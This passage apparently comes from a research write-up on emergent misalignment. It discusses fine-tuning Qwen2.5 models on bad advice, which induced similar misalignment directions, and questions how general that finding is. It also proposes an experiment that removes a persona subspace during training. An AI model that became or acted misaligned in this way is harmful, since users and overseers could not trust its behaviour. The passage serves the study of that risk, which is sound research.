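The original result still stands for the conditions that Soligo and colleagues varied. Copies of one Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, developed similar misalignment directions. This does not show that emergent misalignment has one direction in general, because the subject of the advice changed but the format and the starting model did not. The shared format may have caused much of the agreement. Adding bad legal or careers advice would have made the result look more general without testing the effect of the format.

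The retest is also limited, because its cosines come from two models with 32 billion parameters and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. It shows that the convergence claim fails for some data, but it doesn't show whether larger models or models trained by reinforcement learning would also lack a shared direction.

Crossing content with format in one experiment would test both accounts. Researchers could take a model that becomes clearly misaligned when trained on either advice or code, extract its persona subspace in advance, and remove that subspace while training on harmful and harmless versions of each. If misalignment disappeared in both formats, the persona account would hold for code as well as advice. If it disappeared only for advice, the subspace would have the same limitation as the original direction.
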